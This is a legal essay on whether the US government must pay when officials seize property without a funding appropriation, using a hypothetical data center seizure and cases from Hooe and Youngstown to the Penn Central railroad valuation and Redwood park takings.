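In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court decided whether the government must still pay when Congress promises money and then does not appropriate it. The Affordable Care Act had set up a three-year program to share insurers' risks on the new health insurance exchanges. Insurers that did much better than expected paid into the program, and under the Act the government "shall pay" those that did much worse, according to a formula. If an insurer had $100 million left from premiums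 after administrative costs and paid $112 million in claims, the government owed it $5.7 million.

Losses far exceeded gains, and Congress barred payments from the health department's main accounts in three years of spending bills. More than 100 insurers were affected, according to *Holding Congress to Its Word*, a law article about the case.

The insurers won 8–1. According to Ballotpedia's *Moda Health Plan Inc. v. United States*, the Court held that the statute obliged the government to pay the full amount in the formula, that the spending clauses did not repeal that obligation, and that the insurers could sue under the Tucker Act. Two weeks later, government lawyers in another insurer's case acknowledged in a *Joint Status Report* (2020) that the obligation was "neither contingent on nor limited by the availability of appropriations or other funds".

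The government had argued that the Antideficiency Act prevented any such debt from arising without an appropriation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that Congress had created the debt itself. The Act limits what officials may do, but under its exception for obligations "authorized by law", Congress can bind the United States to pay before appropriating the money.

### From "shall pay" to "may seize"

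If a statute lets an agency seize data centers but doesn't mention payment, it contains no promise like the one to the insurers. An owner can recover under a statute only if a court can fairly interpret it as requiring compensation, a test that *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* traces to a 2003 case. The data center's owner would have to rely on the Takings Clause instead.

The owner is in one respect better off than the insurers were, because Congress could have ended their program for future years but cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment. But the insurers could calculate their claims from a formula, while the owner has to prove that a taking occurred, that Congress authorized it, and what the building was worth.

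*Maine* helps the official less, because the official needs a law that authorizes the debt as well as the seizure. If Congress orders the agency to take a named building by a certain date, the order should authorize both, since the official cannot obey it without creating the debt. If Congress only permits the agency to acquire the data centers it needs, the official could wait for an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act is a good reason to wait.

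### An office building in Washington

An older case shows the risk of relying on a general permission. In 1883 Congress told the Secretary of the Interior to provide "suitable and convenient rooms" for the new Civil Service Commission. In 1900 the Secretary leased all but the basement of a building at E and Eighth streets for $4,000 a year, the amount Congress had appropriated. The Commission occupied the basement as well.

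The owners asked for $6,000 a year. The Secretary requested that sum from Congress, which appropriated $4,000 again and later $4,500. After five years the owners sued for $9,000, roughly the difference between the building's rental value and what they had received.

The owners lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hooe v. United States* (1910). Justice Harlan, who had written *Cherokee Nation* twenty years earlier, relied on the forerunner of the Antideficiency Act and on laws that forbade new rental contracts in Washington until Congress had appropriated the rent. Congress had also described each year's appropriation as "full compensation". The Secretary therefore could not bind the government to pay more, either by signing a lease or by occupying the basement and leaving the owners to invoke the Fifth Amendment.

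Harlan wrote that an officer who takes property without express or necessarily implied authority from Congress does not act for the government, and that the owner's remedy is then "with Congress, and not with the courts".

The owners' lawyers had argued that spending laws restrict officials, not citizens, and that too small an appropriation cannot cancel a constitutional debt. A similar position won in *Maine* 110 years later, but there Congress itself had promised to pay the insurers, whereas in *Hooe* it had repeatedly refused to pay more for the building.

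Later cases make it hard to use *Hooe* against every owner of property taken without an appropriation. A government lawyer could argue that the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to create unfunded debts, so no official can have authority for an unfunded taking. But the U.S. Supreme Court found Harlan's rule no obstacle in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases*, even though the money for the railroads might fall short, and in *Preseault* a limit on payments did not narrow the power to create trails.

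These cases depend on whether Congress authorized the agency to take the property. A spending limit matters only if it also limits what the agency may take. Congress came close to imposing such a limit in *Hooe* when it set the rent each year and forbade anyone to commit the government to more. If Congress instead orders the seizure of one data center and appropriates $80 million "in full compensation", the seizure is authorized, but Congress cannot make that amount final.

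The official who takes the property must also be the one Congress authorized to take it. In *United States v. North American Co.* (1920), an army general occupied a company's land before the Secretary of War approved the occupation. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the general's occupation before that approval did not make the government liable, because Congress had given the power to the Secretary alone.

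In 1941, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to boats that an army engineer had wrongly taken back from a man who was leasing them. Congress had passed a special act that let the Court of Claims hear his claim. Harlan had this kind of remedy in mind, and it is available only if Congress chooses to grant it.

### The steel mills

An owner who cannot sue for compensation has a much better case for an injunction. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman did not rely on any statute authorizing the seizure. The government argued that the companies should seek compensation afterwards, as the farmer Kincaid had to do in *Hurley*.

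The Supreme Court disagreed in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It noted that *Hooe* and similar cases "cast doubt" on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and that the companies' losses would be hard to measure. It then voted six to three to uphold an injunction, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President power to seize the mills.

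Justice Douglas, who later dissented in the railroad case, wrote separately that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because a seizure creates a duty to pay and only Congress can raise the money. On this view, the owner's right to compensation is a reason to deny the President the power to take property alone.

The steel companies won in less than two months, but an owner who needs a year to get an injunction may receive no compensation for that year under *Hooe*.

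### The eviction moratorium

The federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic raised this problem nationwide. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, ordered landlords not to evict tenants for unpaid rent if the tenants declared economic hardship. The CDC relied on a 1944 law about preventing the spread of disease between states.

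Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then extended it several more times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the order take effect, finding the challengers "virtually certain" to prove that the CDC had exceeded its authority.

Other landlords had sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case, *Darby Development Co. v. United States*, because the CDC had lacked authority for its order, which was also why the ban was unlawful.

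The Federal Circuit reversed in August 2024 by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), Judge Sharon Prost assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory power but held that an unlawful action can still be "authorized" for a takings claim. An action is normally authorized if officials act within the general scope of their duties, for example by carrying out a statute in good faith. It is not authorized if it falls outside those duties or if Congress has clearly forbidden it.

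Prost found support in an 1888 case in which Congress had let the Secretary of War take land within a survey for a dam. The Supreme Court held that the United States would have to pay even if the Secretary had taken some land outside the survey. Prost read *Hooe* as a case about an explicit limit on rent. She also distinguished a 1978 decision in which owners could not recover for a proposed expansion of a military base, because Congress had twice rejected the expansion.

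By contrast, Congress had extended the CDC's order and appropriated $46.55 billion in rental assistance. Prost concluded that paying the landlords would not undermine Congress's control of spending. She added that under the government's theory, officials could occupy a building, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they never had the right to be there.

Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. He thought that officials who exceed their statutory authority cannot make the Treasury liable, and that the majority contradicted many earlier decisions. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), a National Apartment Association article, reports that Dyk warned the liability could exceed $50 billion. He thought owners in this position should seek an injunction.

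Dyk's reading is closer to *Hooe*. Harlan accepted that officials might use property in good faith for public purposes, but still held that if Congress had not authorized the use, the owner must ask Congress for relief. Prost has the stronger practical argument, because an injunction does not compensate owners for the months before a judge grants it. The moratorium lasted almost a year, partly because the courts kept it in force while the government appealed.

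In June 2025 the full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Judge Raymond Chen agreed that the panel had followed the circuit's precedent but thought the question deserved the Supreme Court's guidance. *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* (2025), a post on the property law blog inversecondemnation, quotes judges on both sides who called for clarity or stressed the case's importance.

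The Solicitor General obtained more time to appeal but had filed no petition when the deadline passed on November 3, 2025, as Poist reported. The case was due to return to the Court of Federal Claims, where the landlords still had to prove their losses. The Federal Circuit applied the same test in *Ligado* in March 2026.

Suppose an agency seizes the data center under an old emergency law and a court later holds that the law does not cover data centers. Under *Darby*, the owner could still recover for the time the agency held the building, as long as the agency's officials had acted in good faith within their duties. The claim would be much weaker if Congress had considered and rejected such seizures. The steel companies might have faced this problem, because in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in labor disputes.

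### Reading an agency's powers narrowly

A court can also limit what the Treasury might have to pay by deciding at the outset that an agency has no power to take property. In 1992 the FCC ordered local telephone companies to provide space in their switching centers for competitors' equipment, with the competitors paying reasonable costs. The FCC relied on its power to order "physical connections" between carriers.

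At the time, courts usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but Judge David Sentelle refused to in the D.C. Circuit's *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994). A permanent physical occupation is always a taking, so under the FCC's reading, every use of the power would be a taking. If the competitors paid less than just compensation, the telephone companies could sue the United States for the rest. Deference would let agencies use vague statutes to create liability "both massive and unforeseen" and so intrude on Congress's power over taxes and spending.

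Sentelle then found no clear authority for the requirement to provide space. A cable can connect two networks without the competitor occupying part of the building. In a comparable railroad law, Congress had separately let regulators open one railroad's terminals to another and had provided for compensation. The court struck down the requirement.

The FCC's order could have survived if the Treasury faced no risk, and *Hooe* seemed to support the argument that it faced none, because if vague statutes do not authorize takings, the government owes nothing for them. Sentelle replied that owners would then have no remedy when the authority for a taking was unclear. A court reviewing the order would uphold it as lawful, while the Court of Federal Claims would deny compensation because the taking was unauthorized. He also observed that the claims court interpreted implied authority broadly enough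 to make the government pay.

### Does *Bell Atlantic* conflict with the 1974 rule?

Judge A. Raymond Randolph thought officials may take property even when Congress has appropriated nothing for it. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit heard *Building Owners & Managers Ass'n International v. Federal Communications Commission*, a challenge to an FCC rule about antennas on rented property. Randolph wrote separately that *Bell Atlantic* was wrong and that the court should overrule it. He reasoned that if the owner can sue under the Tucker Act, the taking is constitutional, so a court has no constitutional doubt to avoid. The Supreme Court had said in 1985 that a possible taking is no reason to interpret a program narrowly if compensation is available.

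Randolph also cited the 1974 decision for the point that Congress had agreed to pay for authorized takings, even those it had not foreseen. If Congress dislikes the cost of an agency's rule, it can overturn the rule by statute.

The two decisions are nevertheless compatible. The 1974 decision concerned whether owners could still sue over a transfer that Congress had plainly authorized, whereas in *Bell Atlantic* the court had to decide whether Congress had authorized the taking at all. Brennan's warning in footnote 36 about committing Congress to a cash purchase it might have refused even gives Sentelle some support.

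Congress's control over spending justifies *Bell Atlantic* better than doubt about whether the owner will be paid, which Randolph rightly rejects as a basis for the decision. Randolph answers the spending argument by saying that Congress can reverse the agency. That answer is weak for a large seizure because the President could veto the reversal, and the government would already owe compensation for the time it had held the property.

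*Bell Atlantic* now matters less for ordinary agency rules because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But its reasoning about the Treasury could still help an owner who wants to stop an expensive seizure. Congress can answer that objection by writing more clearly, as it did in 1996 when it expressly required local telephone companies to provide space for competitors' equipment. The D.C. Circuit (2000) noted that legal battles over the space continued even after that.

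### Four ways a seizure can begin

The table combines these rules for the $100 million data center. It assumes that Congress has not withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy.

| Authority to seize | Money for compensation | The official | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Appropriated | Acts lawfully if the appropriation covers the price. | Can claim the full price but probably cannot stop the seizure. |
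| Clear | None | May violate the Antideficiency Act, unless the seizure statute also authorizes the debt. | Can sue for the full price but probably cannot stop the seizure. |
| Unclear | Appropriated | Can point to the appropriation as evidence of authority. | Can seek an injunction, but has a better chance of compensation. |
| Unclear | None | Risks exceeding both the seizure statute and the Antideficiency Act. | Has the best case for an injunction, and may recover for the time before it under *Darby*. |

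If Congress has clearly authorized the seizure but provided no money, the owner might ask a judge to stop it, arguing that the official is violating the Antideficiency Act. *Hurley* suggests that the judge would refuse, because Kincaid could not get an injunction even assuming that officials had broken a statute.

When an agency's authority to take property is unclear, an appropriation helps establish it only if the appropriation is specific. If Congress appropriates $100 million to acquire data centers, it must expect the agency to acquire some, although it may have meant voluntary purchases. A general increase in the agency's budget would prove very little.

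When officials have neither the authority nor an appropriation to take property, the owner has to choose which suit to bring first. An injunction could return the building sooner, but seeking it first can bar the owner's Tucker Act suit, a risk that the Nevada church Roca Solida faced.

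## Who sets the price, and what happened when a special court valued the railroads?

In 1888 Congress told the Secretary of War to acquire a lock and dam on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania. The company that owned it charged boats a toll to pass. The Secretary could pay up to about $162,000. If the company refused to sell, he was to condemn the property, and whoever set the price was to ignore the company's right to collect tolls. The award was $209,000, which covered the lock and dam but not the right to collect tolls.

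In *Monongahela Navigation Company v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the right to collect tolls too. Justice David Brewer wrote that Congress may decide what property the public needs, but the courts must decide the compensation, since otherwise the government would set the price of its own purchase.

Congress can still make the data center's owner a first offer of $80 million, send a dispute about the price to a compensation board, and choose the court that reviews the board's figure. It may also be able to pay in something other than cash. But it cannot make the $80 million final or tell the board to value the servers at nothing, because that would repeat its mistake about the tolls.

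### Juries and judges

Owners have no constitutional right to have a jury set the price. In *Bauman v. Ross* (1897), a case about land for streets in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held that commissioners may estimate just compensation, whether a court or the executive appoints them. Congress often allows juries anyway. Under the federal rules for direct condemnation, either side can usually demand a jury, although the judge may appoint a three-member commission instead. If Congress has created a special tribunal to set the price, that tribunal decides.

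An owner who sues in the Court of Federal Claims gets no jury, and the judge serves a 15-year term instead of having life tenure. Life tenure is meant to protect judges from pressure by the rest of the government, which is always the defendant in this court. Michigan landowners objected to the lack of a jury and a life-tenured judge in *Brott v. United States*, a dispute over a former railway line that had become a trail. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them in 2017, reasoning that nobody can sue the United States without its consent, so Congress may choose the court and leave out the jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

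*Brott* is one appeals court's decision, and its reasoning is weaker if the Fifth Amendment itself gives owners a right to sue. Owners also gained an argument in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove fraud to a jury before it can collect penalties. But in that case the government was making the accusation. People have sued the United States for money without juries since the Court of Claims opened in 1855, and an owner who challenged that practice would probably lose.

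For the railroads, Congress avoided the problem by using judges who already had life tenure. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a panel of federal judges that assigns related cases chose the Special Court's three members, who were appeals judges Henry Friendly and Carl McGowan and district judge Roszel Thomsen. By October 1976, appeals judge John Minor Wisdom had replaced McGowan.

### Certificates of value

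In 1973, Congress capped the estates' USRA bonds at $500 million. In February 1976, two months before the transfer, it replaced the bonds with certificates of value. Under *45 USC 746*, the United States pledged its full faith and credit to redeem the certificates in cash by December 31, 1987.

The certificates were blank when USRA deposited them, and the Special Court had to work out the amount:

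1. It would start with net liquidation value, roughly what a railroad could have raised by closing down and selling its property.
2. It would subtract the value of other benefits the railroad had received under the Rail Act.
3. It would add compensation for erosion, if the railroad had run at a loss for longer than the Constitution allowed.
4. It would add interest at 8 percent, compounded annually, from the day of the transfer.

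On redemption, the government would subtract the market value of the railroad's Conrail stock, along with any dividends and certain payments from resold property, and pay the rest in cash. Suppose a railroad's property had a net liquidation value of $100 million and no other adjustments applied. After five years the certificates would be worth about $147 million. The government would then pay $107 million if the Conrail stock was worth $40 million, or the full $147 million if the stock was worthless.

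The certificates therefore moved the risk of Conrail's failure from the railroads' creditors to the Treasury. Congress also reversed the fixed limit of 1973 by authorizing appropriations of whatever sums were necessary to redeem the certificates.

A Tucker Act suit became less important, but an owner might still need one. Friendly (1977), in *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306*, explained that the certificates covered net liquidation value, which could be less than the constitutional minimum. If it was, the owner would have to sue for the difference. Congress could have prevented this shortfall by basing the certificates on the constitutional minimum.

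### Payment in stock and certificates

The railroads' owners still objected to receiving anything but cash. The 1974 decision had dealt only with Penn Central, and 52 of the other companies had a stronger argument because they were not bankrupt. Most of the 52 were solvent only formally. Many had leased their lines to a bankrupt railroad, often for 999 years, and some counted rent they had never collected as income. The Norwich & Worcester Railroad had not run its own line for more than a century and had three employees.

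Friendly upheld the form of payment for all of them in October 1977. He held that Congress could use its bankruptcy power over these companies because they had long been part of the bankrupt systems. That reasoning would not apply to an independent, profitable company, but he added that the court would have approved the payment even without that reasoning. He wrote that compensation must be certain and equal in value to the property, and that the certificates met that test because anyone could price them by comparing them with other federal debt. Courts had required cash in some older cases, but Friendly thought those cases came from a time when owners could not easily sell securities.

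This ruling went further than the Supreme Court had in 1974, when Brennan left the question open for ordinary condemnation. The Supreme Court has never adopted the ruling, but a government that wanted to pay the data center's owner in federal bonds could rely on it. It gives much less support to paying in shares of a new company, because the railroads also had the certificates to make up any shortfall in the shares' value.

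The former owners turned out to need the certificates. Friendly had thought the court was as likely to undervalue Conrail's stock as to overvalue it, but by 1980 the stock was worthless. Under a later section of the U.S. Code, when the government redeems certificates, it treats the stock that the former owners handed over as having no value unless the Special Court has found otherwise.

### Scrap or working railroads?

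The court had more difficulty determining how much the railroads had been worth. Nobody had made serious offers for them, because by early 1973 everyone expected something like the Rail Act. The court therefore had to imagine what the owners would have received if Congress had never passed the Act. In June 1976 the judges asked the parties to brief the main legal questions first, because they feared that sending the case to court-appointed fact-finders without guidance "would produce utter chaos".

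The Department of Transportation argued that liquidation meant selling the railroads for scrap. The government's liquidation plan of March 1976 valued all the transferred property at $685 million, including about 19,000 miles of line, the terminals, and the railroads' equity in their locomotives and cars. Friendly found it "incredible" that all this property was worth so little.

He ruled that the owners could also try to prove what other railroads would have paid to keep the trains running, and that they did not need to show actual offers. States and cities could count as buyers too, since some would have tried to save their commuter lines. The Special Court had already moved in this direction in *Matter of Val. Proc., Rail Reorg. Act* (1976), where the judges were not persuaded by the government's argument that federal regulators would have held such prices down to scrap value.

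But Friendly worried about cities that would have paid almost anything to avoid losing their trains. If the price were based on what they would have paid, a city could in effect decide what the federal government had to pay. He ruled that such an excessive price could not count, and waited for more evidence before deciding where the limit was.

Each railroad also had an incentive to describe a different hypothetical world. Two owners with parallel lines might each claim that the other's line would have closed and that a single buyer would have paid a high price for the remaining one. Friendly told the owners to exchange their proposals and remove as many contradictions as they could before showing the proposals to the government.

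Even a consistent story would not determine a price. Suppose a line was worth $10 million as scrap, and a neighboring railroad would have lost $50 million if the line had closed. The companies could have agreed on any price in between. The New Haven's trustee suggested that bargaining would probably end between the arithmetic and geometric means of the opening offers. With opening offers of $10 million and $50 million, those means are $30 million and about $22 million. Friendly saw no assurance of that, because a confident negotiator may hardly move from the opening offer.

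### What the owners wanted

The owners asked the court to consider what it would cost to build the railroads again. Penn Central estimated this at about $13 billion at the end of 1970, after depreciation. The company's book value was $3.6 billion at the end of 1975. Both figures included property that Penn Central kept.

Friendly rejected this measure almost entirely. The owners wanted to leave the railroad business, so they did not need enough money to build another railroad, as a church that loses its building might need to build another church. Railroads in the eastern United States had earned less than 4 percent a year on their book value for a dozen years. He also doubted that anyone could calculate the cost. Experts would have to decide whether the hypothetical railroad would include every old spur to a factory, and whether its trains would run at 10 miles an hour on worn track, as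 some of the real ones did.

The owners also argued that the United States could not have let the railroads close, so the court should ask what the government would have paid in a negotiation. Friendly refused because eminent domain exists partly to prevent owners from charging the government more when it needs their property. Under the same rule, the agency's urgent need for the building would not entitle the data center's owner to a higher price.

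Their complaint about earlier government policy was more sympathetic. By USRA's count, governments had spent more than $450 billion on rival forms of transportation through 1973. Regulators had also kept railroads from cutting their prices to compete and from closing unprofitable lines. Friendly had "little doubt" that such policies had contributed greatly to the railroads' failure. But he held that investors in a long-regulated industry take that risk, so the court would not add back the value that lawful regulation had destroyed. He distinguished this from cases in which an agency had deliberately pushed down the price of property it was about to take.

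### Original cost as a fallback

If the owners could not prove a fair market value, through no fault of their own, Friendly was willing to consider what the railroads had originally cost, less depreciation and perhaps a further deduction for poor maintenance. The best precedent was a 1967 decision by New York's highest court about railway tunnels under the Hudson River. The tunnels had cost about $32 million to build and would have cost more than $400 million to replace, but they lost money and had no scrap value. That court awarded $30 million.

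Original cost measures what investors once spent, and a hopelessly unprofitable railroad may be worth far less. Friendly recognized this and proposed original cost mainly as a check on market estimates that looked unfair. The figure was in the railroads' own accounts, so the parties would not have to argue about imaginary sales. Friendly suggested that they use it to negotiate a settlement.

The Special Court dealt separately with erosion in *Matter of Valuation Proceedings Under §§ 303(c) & 306* (1977). It allowed the railroads a reasonable time to get permission to close, assuming that most would have applied in early 1973. Penn Central still had to prove that its losses had gone beyond that point, and government lawyers thought it was unlikely to win much.

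By October 1977 the judges had ruled out the most extreme positions, but Friendly wrote that everyone still seemed "doomed to spend years in an enterprise as unsatisfying as it will be interminable". Four years after Congress passed the Rail Act, he thought the valuation had barely started.

### The Penn Central settlement

Penn Central had transferred about 80 percent of the property, so the government wanted to settle with it first. Serious talks began only after the company came out of bankruptcy in October 1978. *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (Eizenstat and White, 1980), a memo from two senior aides to President Jimmy Carter, reports that the government first valued the property at about $500 million, while Penn Central demanded about $12 billion. By the date of the memo, November 14, 1980, the likely range was $1.36 billion to $1.5 billion.

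Penn Central was unlikely to accept less than $1.36 billion, because it needed that much to redeem all the securities it had issued in its reorganization. If it settled for less, holders of the lowest-ranking securities might sue. The Attorney General had set an upper limit of $1.5 billion and refused to pay anything for erosion. His lawyers thought the Special Court was more likely to value the property above $1.5 billion than below. The case was also costing the government about $20 million a year.

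Both sides had reasons to hurry. Penn Central was about to buy GK Technologies, partly with its own securities, which a settlement would make more valuable. Carter had just lost the election, so if the talks failed, Penn Central would have to start again with a new administration.

Three days after the memo, the parties announced a settlement that valued the property at $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for president carter on the proposed penn central settlement*. That was the value on April 1, 1976, the day of the transfer. Officials had calculated that $1.5 billion would grow to $2.16 billion with interest, so $1.46 billion would grow to about $2.1 billion on the same terms. In 1973 Congress had limited the bonds for all the bankrupt estates together to less than a quarter of that $2.1 billion.

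Under the draft agreement, Penn Central would give the government its Conrail stock and drop its other claims, including a petition it had filed in the Court of Claims in June 1980. The aides warned Carter that critics might say the government had nationalized Conrail, but the aides argued that Conrail had in practice been nationalized since the Rail Act.

### Paying without a new vote

Congress did not have to approve the settlement. Under the Rail Act, the Department of Transportation could borrow the money from the Treasury and later ask Congress for an appropriation to repay the loan. Eizenstat and White expected critics to call this a back-door payment and to say that the Rail Act was never meant to involve such large sums. The second criticism would have been fair, given what the Act's managers had told the House in 1973.

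But Penn Central would not accept a settlement that depended on Congress unless the price was raised to cover the risk that Congress would reduce the payment. Brennan had dismissed a similar risk in footnote 35 of the 1974 decision, but the company's lawyers evidently thought this one was large enough to charge for. If they had demanded 5 percent more on a price of $1.46 billion, the need for a vote would have cost taxpayers $73 million before interest, even if Congress had paid in full.

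The certificates also had a flaw that nobody had corrected since 1976. By 1980 their 8 percent interest was well below what investors could earn elsewhere. If investors wanted 12 percent, a certificate worth $100 million in late 1980 but not payable until the end of 1987 would have sold for only about $78 million. A background paper sent to Carter with the memo acknowledged that the certificates might therefore be worth less than the Constitution required, even if the Special Court valued the railroad correctly.

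Officials considered letting Penn Central recover the difference in the Court of Claims, but decided to redeem the certificates at once. The possibility of a Tucker Act suit thus gave the government a reason to pay early. A fixed rate in a seizure statute could cause the same problem if market rates rose during a long case.

### Would another court have been faster?

The settlement came more than four and a half years after the transfer, and Penn Central's creditors had been waiting since 1970. That is a poor result for a court that Congress created for this purpose and that included some of the country's most respected judges. But the judges resolved many of the legal questions within 19 months of the transfer. Penn Central's bankruptcy then delayed the negotiations for another year.

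Most of the delay came from the question Congress had asked the court to answer. Friendly thought Congress had expected something like the earlier valuation of the New Haven railroad, which had taken three and a half years for a much smaller property with only one seller. Ordinary courts would also have had to decide what several bankrupt railroads could have sold in a market that never existed. They might have done worse, because separate courts could have accepted contradictory accounts of the same lines.

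The Special Court probably helped the parties settle. Its rulings made both the scrap figure and the reconstruction cost much harder to defend. Eizenstat and White, who worked for the side opposing Penn Central, reported that the company's claim had fallen substantially during the litigation. Penn Central's wish to buy GK Technologies may have contributed as much to the settlement. Nobody can say how much time the specialist court saved, because no similar group of railroads went through an ordinary court.

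No court ever decided the value of Penn Central's property, so it is also impossible to say whether $1.46 billion was just compensation. The government's own lawyers expected a higher award, which suggests that the owners gave up some money to be paid sooner. But the lawyers could have been wrong, and the owners also avoided the risk of a lower award.

The railroads are an imperfect guide to other seizures. They were losing money, and nobody had recently tried to buy them. A court would have better evidence of the value of a company with profits and recent share sales, though the owners might have more to argue about. The payment is also weak evidence that Congress would honor a huge judgment it had not expected. Congress had pledged the country's credit in 1976, before anyone knew the price, and by 1980 it had given the Department of Transportation a way to borrow the money.

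The case continued for the other railroads after the settlement with Penn Central. The Special Court was still ruling on valuation in *Matter of Valuation Proceedings, Etc* (1981) and *In the Matter of the Valuation Proceedings Under §§ 303(c) and 306* (1983). Congress did not arrange to reassign the court's remaining cases until 1996, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

Even without a faster court, Congress could have helped the owners by letting Penn Central collect about $500 million, the government's own opening figure for the company, in 1976 while the two sides argued about the rest. Instead, Penn Central's certificates were still on deposit with the Special Court in November 1980.

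## How can a statute secure payment before the final award?

Penn Central's certificates of value guaranteed it a price, but the company could not spend them during the litigation. Other federal statutes have given owners part of the money on the day of the taking or soon afterwards, usually through a deposit in court.

### Depositing the government's estimate

The Declaration of Taking Act lets the government take land as soon as it deposits its own estimate of the price with a court. Congress passed the Act in 1931, mainly so that work on public buildings could start quickly and create jobs during the Depression, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kirby Forest Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1984).

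The agency first files an ordinary condemnation case. At any time before judgment, it can add a declaration that identifies the land, the public use, the legal authority for the taking and the estimated compensation. Under the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, title passes to the government once the agency has filed the declaration and deposited the estimated amount. The judge decides when the owner must leave, but an appeal does not delay the transfer of title.

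The owner can ask the judge to release the deposit immediately, and interest runs only on any amount the court later awards above it. Suppose the agency deposits $80 million for the data center, and four years later the court values the center at $100 million. The owner has had the use of $80 million throughout and now receives another $20 million, plus $4 million in simple interest at 5 percent. Without the deposit, the interest would have been $20 million. The deposit saves the Treasury $16 million in interest, but the Treasury must pay the $80 million four years sooner.

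The agency chooses the estimate, and the owner cannot keep the building by disputing it. If the agency deposited only $40 million, it would still get title that day, but it would owe $12 million in interest instead of $4 million. If the estimate is too high, the government can reclaim the excess, which the owner may already have spent. The U.S. Supreme Court (1943) upheld a judgment requiring California landowners to repay part of a deposit after a jury valued their land at less than the deposit.

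An agency head may use this procedure only if he or she believes that the award "probably will be within any limits Congress prescribes". The test is the official's belief at the time of filing, so it prevents deliberate overspending but not overspending caused by a bad estimate. If Congress has set a limit of $90 million, an official who expects an award of $80 million can go ahead. If the court then awards $100 million, the government keeps the building and the court must enter judgment for the $20 million deficiency. An official who already expects an award of $100 million cannot use the procedure.

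The deposit also strengthens the owner's claim to the rest of the money. In *Lee v. United States* (1932), a court in Washington held that when the government deposits money from an appropriation and then takes the property, it pledges its credit for the full award.

### Paying before the taking

An agency that is not in a hurry can leave out the declaration. In this "straight condemnation", the court sets the price first, and the government gets title only when it pays. This protects the owner well but doesn't guarantee a sale, because the government can drop the case if it decides the price is too high. It must then reimburse the owner's reasonable legal costs.

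In August 1978 the government filed such a case against Kirby Forest Industries for more than 2,000 acres of Texas timberland. A commission valued the land at $2,331,202 as of March 1979, but the government did not pay until March 1982. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the taking happened on the day of payment, so the company was not entitled to interest for the three years in between. But the company was entitled to the land's value in 1982, so the trial court had to consider whether that value had changed since 1979.

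Justice Thurgood Marshall observed that the company could have been paid sooner by announcing plans to cut down the trees. The government would probably have filed a declaration of taking to save them. The data center's owner could similarly threaten to remove the servers. An agency that needed the building in an emergency would not want to wait for a trial anyway.

Straight condemnation can take years, partly because the courts have so many cases. GAO reported that one National Park Service project accounted for more than 10,000 pending condemnation cases in September 1979.

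### Paying 75 percent in advance

Congress has often used a different formula for wartime requisitions. An owner who rejects the government's price receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. Congress used this formula in the First World War and again in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the President requisition equipment, supplies and materials needed for national defense. The Act gave owners three years to sue. Its requisition powers lapsed in 1953.

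A similar clause survives in section 606 of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *War Powers of President*. The section allows the President to let federal departments use or control radio stations during a national emergency, and wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and President Truman revoked it in 1947. If a President invoked the powers today, the director of the White House science office would set the compensation under an existing delegation.

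Suppose Congress applied this clause to the data center and the official set the price at $80 million. The owner could accept $80 million and end the dispute, or take $60 million and sue. If the court valued the building at $100 million, the owner would receive the other $40 million at the end of the case.

The owner therefore has $20 million less during the lawsuit than under the Declaration of Taking Act, which would make the whole $80 million available. Withholding a quarter gives the government some protection if its estimate is too high, but it also pressures owners who are short of cash to accept a low offer. The Treasury also owes more interest. Over four years at 5 percent, it would owe $8 million on the unpaid $40 million, compared with $4 million on the $20 million that a full deposit would leave unpaid.

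Another weakness of Section 606 is that the President certifies the price to Congress "for appropriation and payment", so the owner might wait for a vote before receiving even the first $60 million. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this step by having the Commission itself determine and pay compensation for property other than real estate. An owner who objects gets 75 percent of that amount from the Commission before suing, though such an advance is quick only if the agency already has the money.

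### Redwoods

Congress can also transfer property directly by statute. It took land this way twice for Redwood National Park in northern California: about 28,800 acres of private land on October 2, 1968, and another 48,000 acres on March 27, 1978. Under the U.S. Code section *Acquisition of land*, the government got title and the right to immediate possession on those dates, so timber companies could not cut down the trees during the months a condemnation case would have taken.

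The price was much harder to control. Congress had authorized $92 million for the 1968 taking. GAO (1979) reported that by the end of 1978 the owners had won about $190 million in land and cash, and claims for another $58 million were still in court. Four timber companies had received $27.3 million of their awards as interest.

The Park Service gave Congress an estimate of $359 million for the 1978 taking. The companies would not let its staff onto the land to count trees, so the staff used maps, aerial photographs and corrected figures from 1967. They assumed the land was worth $350 an acre and held about 1.557 billion board feet of timber, worth $220 per thousand. That comes to $16.8 million for the land and $342.6 million for the timber.

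The estimate left out interest and any loss in value of the land the companies kept, although courts had awarded both after the first taking. GAO found that nobody had surveyed the boundaries before title passed. The survey alone could take two years, and GAO did not expect a final settlement until the mid-1980s.

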